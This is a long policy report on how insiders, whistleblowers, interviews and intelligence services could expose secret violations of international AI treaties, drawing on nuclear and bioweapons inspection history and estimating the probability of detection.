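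The engineer was the first to report the magnets, the photographs confirmed the report, and Iraq's admission and documents supplied the proof. The work had gone on for about nine years. Inspectors probably could not have followed up the tip without Iraq's defeat, because the ordinary rules did not let them turn up at a military base.

Inspectors had evidence of Iraq's biological weapons programme before Hussein Kamel, whom popular accounts often credit with exposing it, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons industries. Inspectors had already learned from suppliers' records that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, and Iraq could not account for much of it. On 1 July, five weeks before Kamel left, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, but it still denied having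 put them into weapons.

Kamel's defection ended that denial. Iraqi officials expected him to talk, so they admitted filling bombs and missile warheads. They also led inspectors to hundreds of thousands of pages of documents on a chicken farm and said Kamel had hidden them there. Iraq disclosed a plan to make a bomb quickly from the uranium in reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that Iraq dropped this plan only because wartime bombing had happened to destroy other equipment it needed.

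Kamel also told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the war. In 2002 American officials cited his defection as evidence that Iraq could deceive inspectors, but they left out this part of his account. Kamel was no longer alive to correct them. He had returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

### Who found Natanz

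In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, named two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak, at a press conference in Washington. It described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December, private analysts used commercial satellite images to identify the site as an enrichment plant.

Although the group usually gets the credit for discovering Natanz, Baker finds it convincing that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about the site. Journalists have also reported that Israel gave the group its information, while the group credits its own network inside Iran. If American intelligence was first, the press conference mainly made the site public, which put pressure on Iran to let inspectors in. None of these accounts shows whether a person or a satellite first found the site, so Natanz is weak evidence for the value of insiders.

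The IAEA's director visited Natanz in February 2003 and saw centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Building the plant in secret was not clearly a violation, because Iran's agreement at the time required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran had more clearly violated the agreement by importing uranium in 1991 without reporting it and using some of it to test centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran. It admitted the tests in October 2003, after inspectors wiped surfaces at the workshop and found particles of enriched uranium. Many of the particles turned out to have come from Pakistan on second-hand parts, so the samples were more useful for disproving Iran's account than for establishing what it had made.

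The IAEA's governing board formally found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, about 20 years after the centrifuge work began. Iran declared another hidden enrichment plant, Fordow, in 2009, reportedly only after learning that Western intelligence had found the site, according to Baker.

### How plutonium samples contradicted North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, partly because other countries were worried about a reactor that US intelligence had spotted under construction at Yongbyon. Its inspection agreement took effect in April 1992, nearly five years late according to the United Nations. At first its officials sounded relaxed about inspections, and the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the foreign minister had told American visitors the IAEA could "see anything it likes".

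In May North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb. Plutonium forms inside a reactor's uranium fuel, and workers have to dissolve the used fuel and chemically extract the plutonium for a weapon. The government said it had done this only once at its main plant, in the spring of 1990, with a few damaged fuel rods.

Inspectors in North Korea took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the sealed cabinets where workers handled the finished product. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains how laboratories in Europe and the United States used the samples to test North Korea's declaration.

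One test worked like a clock. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which slowly decays into another element, americium-241. Extraction removes the americium, so freshly separated plutonium starts with almost none. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14.3 years, so after t years the share that has turned into americium is

1 − 2^(−t/14.3)

That comes to about 5% after one year, 9% after two and 14% after three. A chemist can measure both substances to work out when someone purified the plutonium. If North Korea had purified plutonium only in 1990, every sample should have given roughly that date. The samples instead pointed to separate rounds of purification in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

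Another test compared the plutonium with the waste. Chemical extraction cannot change the proportions of plutonium isotopes, because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. If 3% of the plutonium in a batch of fuel is plutonium-240, the figure should be 3% in both the product and the traces left in the waste. In North Korea's samples the proportions differed, so some of the waste must have come from other fuel. Fuel also contains more plutonium-240 the longer it stays in a reactor. The measurements implied that the fuel had spent longer there than North Korea claimed, and would therefore have yielded more plutonium.

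North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that inspectors had misjudged how the reactor had run. Some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but not those from the cabinets. Inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was missing. North Korea might have hidden a few tens of grams if the extra fuel came from a small research reactor, or several kilograms, enough for a bomb, if it came from the larger reactor at Yongbyon.

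Satellite photographs suggested where to look for evidence at Yongbyon in North Korea. In the autumn of 1992, IAEA member states gave the agency information about two camouflaged waste sites there. Early American photographs showed a two-storey building near the separation plant, with trenches between the two that could have held pipes. In later photographs, earth covered the lower storey. Inspectors had visited the building in September, before they received this information, and had seen only one floor.

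International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors asked North Korea to let them return and take samples from below ground. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that North Korea refused because the sites were military and because the agency had used information from a third party. The agency replied that it could not ignore the information because its own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration. In February 1993 it formally asked for a special inspection. North Korea announced in March that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in non-compliance.

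The measurements gave the first specific evidence of undeclared plutonium within about two months of the first inspection, roughly three years after the earliest undeclared work. The formal finding came another nine months later. It was made because North Korea refused access and the agency could not verify the country's declaration, not because anyone had proved that North Korea had a bomb.

Inspectors might have learned the Yongbyon reactor's history from the fuel still inside it, because rods from known positions would have shown whether the original fuel had ever been removed. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel with a new, faster machine and would not let inspectors select rods as they came out. Within weeks inspectors could no longer tell where each rod had been. Technical monitoring had quickly detected a false declaration, but it could not force the government to preserve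 the remaining evidence. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Curveball

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, arrived in Germany and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had helped to build laboratories on lorries for making biological weapons. The Germans passed his account to the United States under the codename Curveball but would not let American officers question him. American military intelligence issued about 100 reports based on his claims.

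On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council and cited an eyewitness. Iraq had hidden a real biological programme until 1995, and mobile laboratories would have explained why inspectors couldn't find a new one. Other informants seemed to support the story, but American military intelligence had already warned that one of them was a fabricator. Officials still used his claims in the speech.

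Physical evidence contradicted Curveball before the war. He had said that lorries drove in and out through one end of a particular building, but satellite pictures showed a wall in the way. Analysts attributed the wall to Iraqi deception. UN inspectors visited the site three days after Powell's speech and found the wall and no trace of biological agents. The invasion began the following month. Later searches found no mobile weapons laboratories, and the CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in 2004. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

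An informant who lies about a secret weapons programme can do more damage than one who lies in a doping case. An accused athlete can cross-examine a witness, and USADA named the teammates who testified against Armstrong. Intelligence services conceal their sources, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether three reports come from three people or from one. It is also hard for outsiders to interpret a search that finds nothing, because a skilled violator and an innocent country can look the same.

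### What inspectors may ask and states may refuse

North Korea's inspection agreement allowed the IAEA to request a special inspection if it found the government's information inadequate. But the access required the government's agreement. If the government refused, the agency's board could declare the access essential and urgent, and report a further refusal to the Security Council. The council decides how to respond, and its permanent members can veto any penalty. Baker writes that the agency rarely asks for special inspections, because other states expect it to have credible evidence of a violation first.

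After Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, states negotiated a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. It requires countries to declare more buildings and activities, and lets inspectors visit nearly any location to resolve a suspicion, usually with 24 hours' notice. At places the country has not declared, inspectors must start by wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material, and can use other methods only if that does not resolve the question. If a country says it cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors at a nearby location. More than half of the countries without nuclear weapons have accepted the protocol, but many have not.

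Baker also credits the protocol with giving inspectors wide authority to interview people in nuclear programmes. Employees can explain a document or a strange measurement, but they may have to answer to the government afterwards. In late 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq an unusually strong version of this power, allowing them to interview scientists in private and take them abroad with their families. Many scientists nevertheless insisted on a witness or a tape recorder, and none had gone abroad for an interview by the time the war began.

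Intelligence services can decide what to share with inspectors and when. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that Western agencies believed was a secret reactor, and the IAEA received their information only after the attack. The IAEA later concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. One clue was a large purchase of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria said it was for hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its use as filtering acid, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

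States may also watch each other with national technical means, such as satellites and radar. Several treaties between Washington and Moscow barred each side from interfering with the other's technical means, so hiding certain missiles from satellites was itself a violation. These methods suit activities that can be seen or measured from a distance. Baker notes that an international network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Russia had been working on a banned missile for about five years before the United States accused it of a violation, although the missile may not have been identifiable until its later tests. Satellites can detect far less at a laboratory that grows bacteria.

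By Baker's count, the IAEA has investigated hidden facilities in four states. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main reason in Syria, North Korea and Iran, while in Iraq the IAEA had special post-war powers. It did not find a hidden facility mainly through its own routine procedures in any of the four. However, four states is a small sample, and almost all the cases date from before the states concerned had accepted the stronger protocol. An agency's tip may come from a spy, an intercepted call or a photograph, and agencies seldom reveal which, so the count is better evidence for the value of outside intelligence than for the value of insiders.

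Carlson points out in a paper on North Korea that the IAEA's powers extend only as far as the parties agree. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Negotiators worked for years on a protocol to strengthen it, but in 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the negotiating format (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI agreement that would also use interviews, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

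### Insiders who have to leave

A rider whose job Armstrong threatened could still travel freely to meet USADA, but a Soviet weapons scientist needed permission to travel, so Pasechnik waited for a foreign business trip to defect. An insider may also have to leave relatives behind, where the government can punish them. Domestic law won't protect the insider or offer a share of the fine, as American law does for some people who report fraud. Insiders may not be safe even after they get abroad. Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician, described Israel's nuclear weapons work to the Sunday Times in 1986. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he was not reporting a treaty violation. Israeli agents lured him to Italy and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

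Unlike cyclists, weapons scientists can take what they know to foreign intelligence services, which look for people like Pasechnik and can offer them money, a new identity and a home. These services also have strong reasons to act on what they hear, whereas the UCI had reasons to ignore Landis. But the rewards may attract people who have no true information to offer, and an asylum seeker like Curveball may gain more from an exciting story than from an honest one.

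All of these cases became public, so they are weak evidence of how often governments succeed in hiding a programme. Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain unknown. A country that wants to deter its enemies has to let them know that it has the bomb, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. But deterrence gives a government no reason to reveal a programme it has not finished. A biological programme is more likely to stay secret even when it succeeds, because admitting to the weapons means admitting to a treaty violation. The Soviet government never tried to deter anyone with the weapons that Pasechnik described, and historians might still know very little about them without his account and the deaths at Sverdlovsk.

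## Human sources in proposals for verifying AI treaties

The IAEA has relied mainly on intelligence agencies to learn of hidden nuclear facilities, and researchers who design verification for AI agreements expect it to need similar help. Their designs mostly use instruments to check the data centres a country declares, and depend more on people to find the ones it hides. Nobody has tried these designs under an AI treaty, so the researchers' ratings are judgements based on experience in other fields.

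### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how a country uses large numbers of AI chips. They call them layers because each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to get past all of them.

1. Security features inside AI chips record what the chips do.
2. Network taps, which are separate devices, record samples of the data that chips exchange.
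3. Sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, and analysts check whether the declared work accounts for them.
4. Whistleblower programmes let employees report violations.
5. Interviews may bring out violations that employees did not mean to reveal.
6. National intelligence agencies search for violations with spies, intercepted communications and hacking.

The technical layers could be precise, but much of the equipment is not ready. Features inside the chips would have the smallest margin of error, but inspectors might not trust the chips' suppliers, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. The strongest network taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. Sensors are easier to add to an existing data centre, but high precision might require one sensor per chip, or millions in total.

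The human layers need little new technology, so governments could set them up at short notice. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes "implementation-ready", but rate the effectiveness of all three human layers as unclear. Unlike a whistleblower programme, an interview can work without a willing informant, because a person may contradict a colleague or a document by mistake. Interviewers would keep to a narrow range of agreed questions, which protects trade secrets but probably also helps a violator rehearse the answers.

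Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, includes lie-detection research near the bottom of his list of options for finding secret projects. He notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening people, but he thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look.

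Intelligence agencies can work without the other country's cooperation, but their evidence is hard for third parties to check, as the United States' allies found with Curveball. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national governments, because states would see an international agency that could spy as a new threat. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

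Human sources may also protect the technical layers, because each step a state takes to evade them adds possible witnesses. A state that wanted to defeat the security features in its chips would need people to find a weakness, tamper with the hardware or substitute a different design at the factory. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design normally leaves a paper trail and takes several levels of approval. A state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but it might have to hire one of the few companies that have done this before.

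### What other designs ask of people

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, has published several of the most detailed proposals for verifying AI treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how feasible each mechanism is and how long it would take to prepare. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere.

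| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| AI systems that examine secret data and release only the result | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Security that keeps a model's weights in one data centre | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Restrictions on nearly all AI chips | Medium | 2–6 years |

A high rating means governments could set up the mechanism soon, but it does not show how many violations the mechanism would find. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, mainly because other fields have used them. They point out that people can report on things no instrument measures, such as whether a developer is keeping a loosely worded safety promise.

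*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include satellites, five protect whistleblowers, and four use interviews or human intelligence. The proposals overlap heavily, and Scher worked on two of them, so they are not eight independent opinions.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, finding hidden chips will become impractical before the other parts of verification do. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban keeping the equivalent of more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. A cluster just over that limit would be about 600 times smaller than the smallest one satellites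 can reliably find.

Sales records close only part of this gap. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But it matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites. An employee could supply a missing address, though Koopmanschap and Barten warn that smaller sites employ fewer people and so have fewer possible informants.

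A ban on certain kinds of AI research would be even harder to verify. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent to develop, and he knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Of the 28 mechanisms he lists, he thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective against secret projects. For companies that have declared themselves, he prefers automated checks of their code and of what their AI models are doing. He ranks the mechanisms informally, by cost as well as effectiveness, which favors cheap ones like whistleblowing.

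Scher also proposes international search warrants. A judge the host country accepted in advance could approve a search of homes, files and computers. That would give inspectors something like the police powers WADA lacked, although the host country would still have to let them in.

Scher suggests that the verification body assign full-time auditors to declared organisations. He compares them to the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Under the draft agreement, the auditors would come from the United States and China.

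The draft agreement depends heavily on the two countries' intelligence services. Its central technical body would collect and compare information but would not spy. Each party would use its own national technical means and promise not to interfere with other parties' means or hide its activities from them. Scher and colleagues expect governments to spy willingly, because a rival's secret superintelligence would threaten their own security. The same motive may make governments unwilling to share findings that would expose a source.

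### Following one report

The draft agreement would protect an engineer in one of these countries who reported in good faith that her employer was using a declared data centre for training that the agreement forbids. It would also cover contractors, suppliers, officials and other researchers. This breadth is useful because different people know about different violations. According to Baker and colleagues, AI researchers could notice a false account of their own work, while construction workers, security guards, chip suppliers and finance staff might know about a hidden building.

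The engineer could report to the central technical body or directly to another government. If her own government is involved, it may be watching her through cameras in her office or software on her computer, and ordinary anonymous messaging tools would not protect her. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the employer regularly send all the relevant staff to a nearby office that the inspectors secure. Every visit would last the same time, so that a long conversation would not give her away. The employer could keep her at home or send an impostor, but inspectors could check the visitors against published papers and social media, and ask questions that only someone in that job could answer. Sending everyone would be impractical at a supplier as large as the chip manufacturer TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

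At the office, she could read what her employer had declared about her work. Representatives of both sides would supervise her without seeing the screen. The inspectors would take a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. If it matched the hash they already held for the declaration, they would know she had read the same document, without reading it themselves. She could then tell them which parts were false. The two sides would agree in advance on what inspectors may ask, and the employer could learn from its staff if inspectors pressed for trade secrets.

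Under the draft agreement, governments must not let anyone dismiss, prosecute or threaten whistleblowers for reporting violations, and any confidentiality contract that would stop them from reporting is void. Other countries would offer asylum and travel documents to them and their families. These protections are weakest when a whistleblower's own government is the violator, because it controls the border and is already willing to break the agreement.

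The central body must protect her identity, but another rule could expose her, because it requires the body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. If she reports a secret Chinese project, China would receive the report, and a detail that only six people knew could identify her even without her name. Going directly to the United States might be safer, but the Chinese authorities could then dismiss her account as a rival's propaganda.

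In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. At least 87% seemed to have moral motives, though often alongside others. Half first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to outsiders. Those running an international channel should therefore expect to hear from people whose employers already know they are unhappy.

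Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, but Beri and Baker do not conclude that informants have little use for it. Anonymous informants are less likely to become famous, so they are less likely to appear on such lists. The sample also leaves out people who failed or never spoke, so it cannot show which protections would have persuaded those who never spoke to come forward.

Beri and Baker recommend rewarding AI whistleblowers with a share of the penalty, perhaps more than the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays, because they may give up very well-paid careers. The reward has to be smaller than the penalty, or an informant and a violator could arrange a violation, report it and split the profit. Such rewards are hard to apply to a treaty, since a government that breaks one may never pay a fine. Scher and colleagues mention payments as an option but warn that they could look like bribing citizens to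 betray their countries.

The next step depends on where the violation took place. At a declared data centre, inspectors could examine the computing records and equipment already under monitoring. For a hidden site, another country could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a place the government has not declared. The draft agreement gives the government 24 hours to open the site. During that time, other parties are allowed to watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This should make it hard to drive equipment away, as Iraq did in 1991, but the government would probably still have time to erase a disk.

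The bigger obstacle is that the agreement's Executive Council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so each could apparently veto an inspection on its own territory. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Scher notes that no country has ever requested one, so that stronger rule is also untested.

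### Testing a declared record against an insider's copy

A data centre's scheduling log records which job ran on which chips. Inspectors could check it against an insider's copy, as WADA did with the Moscow database.

Suppose a company declares that a data centre with 4,000 AI chips spent all of March answering customers' questions. The engineer's copy of the log shows that 1,500 of the chips spent 20 days training a new model. The hidden job took

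1,500 × 20 × 24 = 720,000 chip-hours

If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the job came to

720,000 × 3,600 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 operations

The draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, so this one is just over the limit.

Inspectors know from the log which chips and days to examine. They could ask for the questions those chips were supposedly used to answer and re-run a sample on computers they trust. They could also check the network traffic records, because chips exchange far more data when they are used to train a model than when they are used to answer questions. Heavy traffic on those 20 days would support the engineer's account.

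Inspectors might have found a violation this large without her. If each check covers one chip on one day and always detects a false entry, there are 4,000 × 31 = 124,000 possible checks, of which 30,000, or 24%, would expose the hidden job. Ten random checks would have about a 94% chance of finding it.

A smaller job is much harder to find. Fifteen chips would perform about 10^22 operations in 20 days, the level at which the draft agreement starts to require approval and monitoring. Only 300 of the 124,000 possible checks would expose the job, so ten random checks would have about a 2% chance of finding it. Inspectors would need nearly 290 random checks for an even chance, but only one if they had an accurate log. These numbers are invented, and real monitoring could look at all the chips at once. Still, an insider seems most useful when the violation is small compared with everything inspectors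 have to check.

The engineer could have forged the log, so inspectors would need to find matching traces on the company's own machines, as WADA's experts did in the Moscow case. She might also be unable to bring them a copy, because Baker and colleagues would bar employees from taking models, data or code out through the reporting channel, to prevent theft. Under their rules, she would probably have to compare the declared log with what she remembers.

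### What the law protects now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees of leading AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who maintains a data centre would usually not be covered. Protected employees can report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

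Anyone with a professional connection to a developer can use an online tool to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act to the European Commission's AI Office. The tool opened in November 2025, but the EU's general protection against retaliation has covered such reports only since 2 August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would give employees a remedy if their employer punished them for reporting AI security weaknesses or violations of federal law.

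These measures cover breaches of domestic or EU law and some dangers to the public. They were not written for an engineer who tells an international body that her government is breaking a treaty. If the project is a state secret, she could be prosecuted for revealing it.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using American export controls to test methods that a later AI agreement might need. One method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower programme could also help to enforce these controls, by collecting tips about smuggled chips. Running the programme alongside the location checks would show how often the two lead to the same chips.

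### Outside evaluators and the US–China dialogue

Some AI companies have promised to let outsiders work on their premises. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to accepting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for external auditors, but according to the Associated Press it is voluntary.

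Embedded evaluators could notice things that a company leaves out of its reports, and employees could talk to them in person. But companies have admitted them voluntarily and could presumably stop, whereas a treaty would oblige companies to accept auditors from a rival country. Neither the evaluators nor the treaty auditors would be present at an undeclared project.

The United States and China would have to agree on any such access. The incident hotline they announced in September carries only what each government chooses to report, so it is of little use for detecting what a government is hiding. Their regular dialogue could eventually cover interviews, protection for informants and inspections.

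## How far the doping and fraud record applies to secret AI projects

The doping and fraud cases are a better guide to a company that breaks an AI agreement without its government's knowledge than to a government that breaks one on purpose. A company's employees could go to prosecutors, but a government that runs a secret AI project controls the prosecutors. Scher and colleagues similarly think that sting operations, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers of AI chips, could catch smugglers but would probably not work against a state-run project.

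### How many people would know

The best published clues to how many people a secret project would involve come from models that companies developed openly. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for three of these models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably omit most of the people who built and ran the data centres. The GPT-4 count, for example, leaves out staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computers.

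Running a data centre takes few people, but building one takes many. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's $100 Billion Stargate Data Center in Texas*, the site in the title was expected to employ 57 people. Microsoft had 325 permanent workers across all its data centres in Texas, but thousands during construction. A national project that also had to build its own factories could be far larger. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

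The table applies the exposure model to these numbers over two years. In the model, the chance of a leak depends on how many people know the secret, how long they know it, and how likely each is to reveal it in a given year. The low rate is Grimes's figure of four in a million per year, and the high rate is one in a thousand. The group sizes are guesses of 20 people for a small vetted group and 5,000 for a project that builds its own site.

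| People who know | Chance of exposure, low rate | Chance of exposure, high rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% | 4% |
| 287 (GPT-4) | 0.2% | 44% |
| 1,254 (Gemini) | 1% | 92% |
| 5,000 | 4% | over 99% |
| 129,000 (Manhattan Project) | 64% | over 99% |

For a project of ordinary size, the answer depends almost entirely on the rate at which insiders report. Scher and colleagues give a reason to expect a high rate. States would probably sign a strict agreement only if many people were worried about AI, and any secret project would employ some of them. But a government can choose staff who aren't worried about AI, or tell its staff that the other side is cheating too.

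Ordinary business secrecy could also keep the rate down. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposed data centres in 14 states and found that in most cases local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. If builders have to sign such agreements on lawful projects, being asked to sign one on an unlawful project would give them no reason for suspicion.

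Adding thousands of builders to the model may also help less than the table implies. In Beri and Baker's sample of famous whistleblowers, more than 90% were insiders, and about 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives. Most Manhattan Project workers did not know they were helping to make a bomb. But an AI treaty could make a junior worker's knowledge more useful. If the treaty requires governments to declare every large group of AI chips, an electrician who wires thousands of them into an undeclared building has seen the violation, even if she doesn't know what they are for.

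Grimes based his low rate on secrets that became public. A party to an AI treaty would need only its own intelligence service to find out about a secret project, which may happen more often. The American public, for example, did not learn of the Manhattan Project until August 1945, but Soviet spies inside it had already passed its secrets to Moscow.

Some violations would depend on a few specialists. A state would probably need experts in hardware security to defeat the security features built into AI chips. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students, and another put the number in Europe at 200 or more. Inspectors might be able to identify most of the leading ones and offer each a safe way to report violations. Many more people can advance the most capable AI, perhaps tens of thousands by Scher's estimate, but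 the group is still small enough for an intelligence agency to notice if many of them changed jobs at once.

### When AI does the research

These headcounts come from projects in which people did most of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs an independent check. It also doesn't show whether the number of staff fell, because it measures only Claude's share of the work. People still supervised the work that Claude led and would presumably have noticed if it broke a treaty.

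If automation eventually replaces staff, human sources could become much less likely to expose a project. Suppose a project needs 50 people instead of Llama 3's 529. At the high rate, the chance of exposure within two years falls from 65% to about 10%. If faster research also lets the project finish in six months, the chance falls to 2.5%.

Automation would not remove every witness. Baker and colleagues expect that people may still lead projects, oversee AI systems, and build and maintain data centres. Builders and maintenance workers can reveal that a hidden site exists, but they are much less likely to know that a declared site is being used to train a forbidden model. Automation therefore probably weakens human sources most at declared sites.

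AI systems might replace some of the lost witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training, but it would need people to do so, and they could reveal it. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that a few years of work could probably make the models of the time follow such agreed principles, but that doing the same for more capable models might be extremely difficult.

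Monitoring would also change if AI systems did the research. Scher points out that they are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. But recording everything an AI system does raises fewer legal and moral objections than recording everything a person does.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important to intelligence agencies. It predicts that AI will flood the world with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure, so agencies will need people they can meet in person. But it warns that security services may use AI to predict where those meetings will happen. A state with good surveillance could therefore make its few remaining insiders harder to reach just when foreign agencies need them more.

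### What a year's delay could cost

The typical workplace fraud in the ACFE's 2026 survey ran for 12 months before anyone noticed. In AI, a year is a long time. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), and the UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), both reported that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months. They measure a task by how long it would take a skilled person. If a violation stays hidden for d months and the length doubles every T months, it grows during the delay by a factor of

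2^(d/T)

With d = 12 and T = 4, capability doubles three times, an eightfold increase. If an AI system could do a day's work when the violation began, its successor could do eight days' work by the time a witness came forward. In the 2007 draft by Dyck and colleagues, frauds that employees exposed at large American companies had run for a median of 20.9 months, long enough for a 37-fold increase at the same doubling time.

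This calculation probably overstates what a secret project would achieve. The trend comes from companies that train models openly with enormous numbers of chips, and a hidden project would usually have fewer. A treaty might also slow the whole field. If the doubling time rose to a year, a 12-month delay in detection would allow only one doubling. An eightfold increase in task length also does not make a system eight times as dangerous. But a state may keep a secret much longer than an embezzler does. Iraq hid its enrichment programme for about nine years.

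A secret AI project discovered late is also harder to undo than doping or fraud. USADA stripped Armstrong of titles he had won more than a decade earlier, and a court can order a company to repay investors. A trained AI model is a set of files, and once a government has copied them, inspectors may never be able to show that it has deleted every copy.

A witness who comes forward late can still expose some violations in time. If a government needs two years to build a hidden data centre, a construction worker who speaks after one year gives other countries time to act before the first training run. So does someone who reports a stockpile of chips that nobody has yet connected.

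A training run on chips that are already working has to be detected sooner. With 529 insiders and the high rate, the chance that anyone exposes a three-month run before it ends is about 12%. Detecting it in time would require precise instruments that measure the chips throughout the run. Baker and colleagues warn that devices attached to the outside of chips leave a margin of error. If the margin is 5% at a site with 100,000 chips, the owner could hide the work of 5,000. Baker and colleagues think such devices suit rules under which a small undeclared share of the computing does little harm. That condition becomes harder to meet as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

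Forbidden research is hard to police because small experiments are almost impossible to detect with instruments, and a discovery can't be undone. But Scher cites industry researchers who say that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. To find out whether their ideas worked, people running a secret project would eventually have to test them on more chips, and instruments are more likely to detect those larger tests.

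Inspectors could also act before they have proof. Baker and colleagues suggest that, in extreme cases, inspectors could demand that a country switch off a suspected group of chips while they investigate. This would shorten the dangerous period between the first alert and a formal finding, but at a high economic cost. A rival could also plant false tips to shut down an honest competitor.

In one scenario, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay undetected and progress fast enough to win. Such a project could still have a good chance of staying hidden. For example, if it had a 60% chance of escaping detection and a 15% chance of moving fast enough if it did, its chance of success would be 9%.

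### What instruments can see

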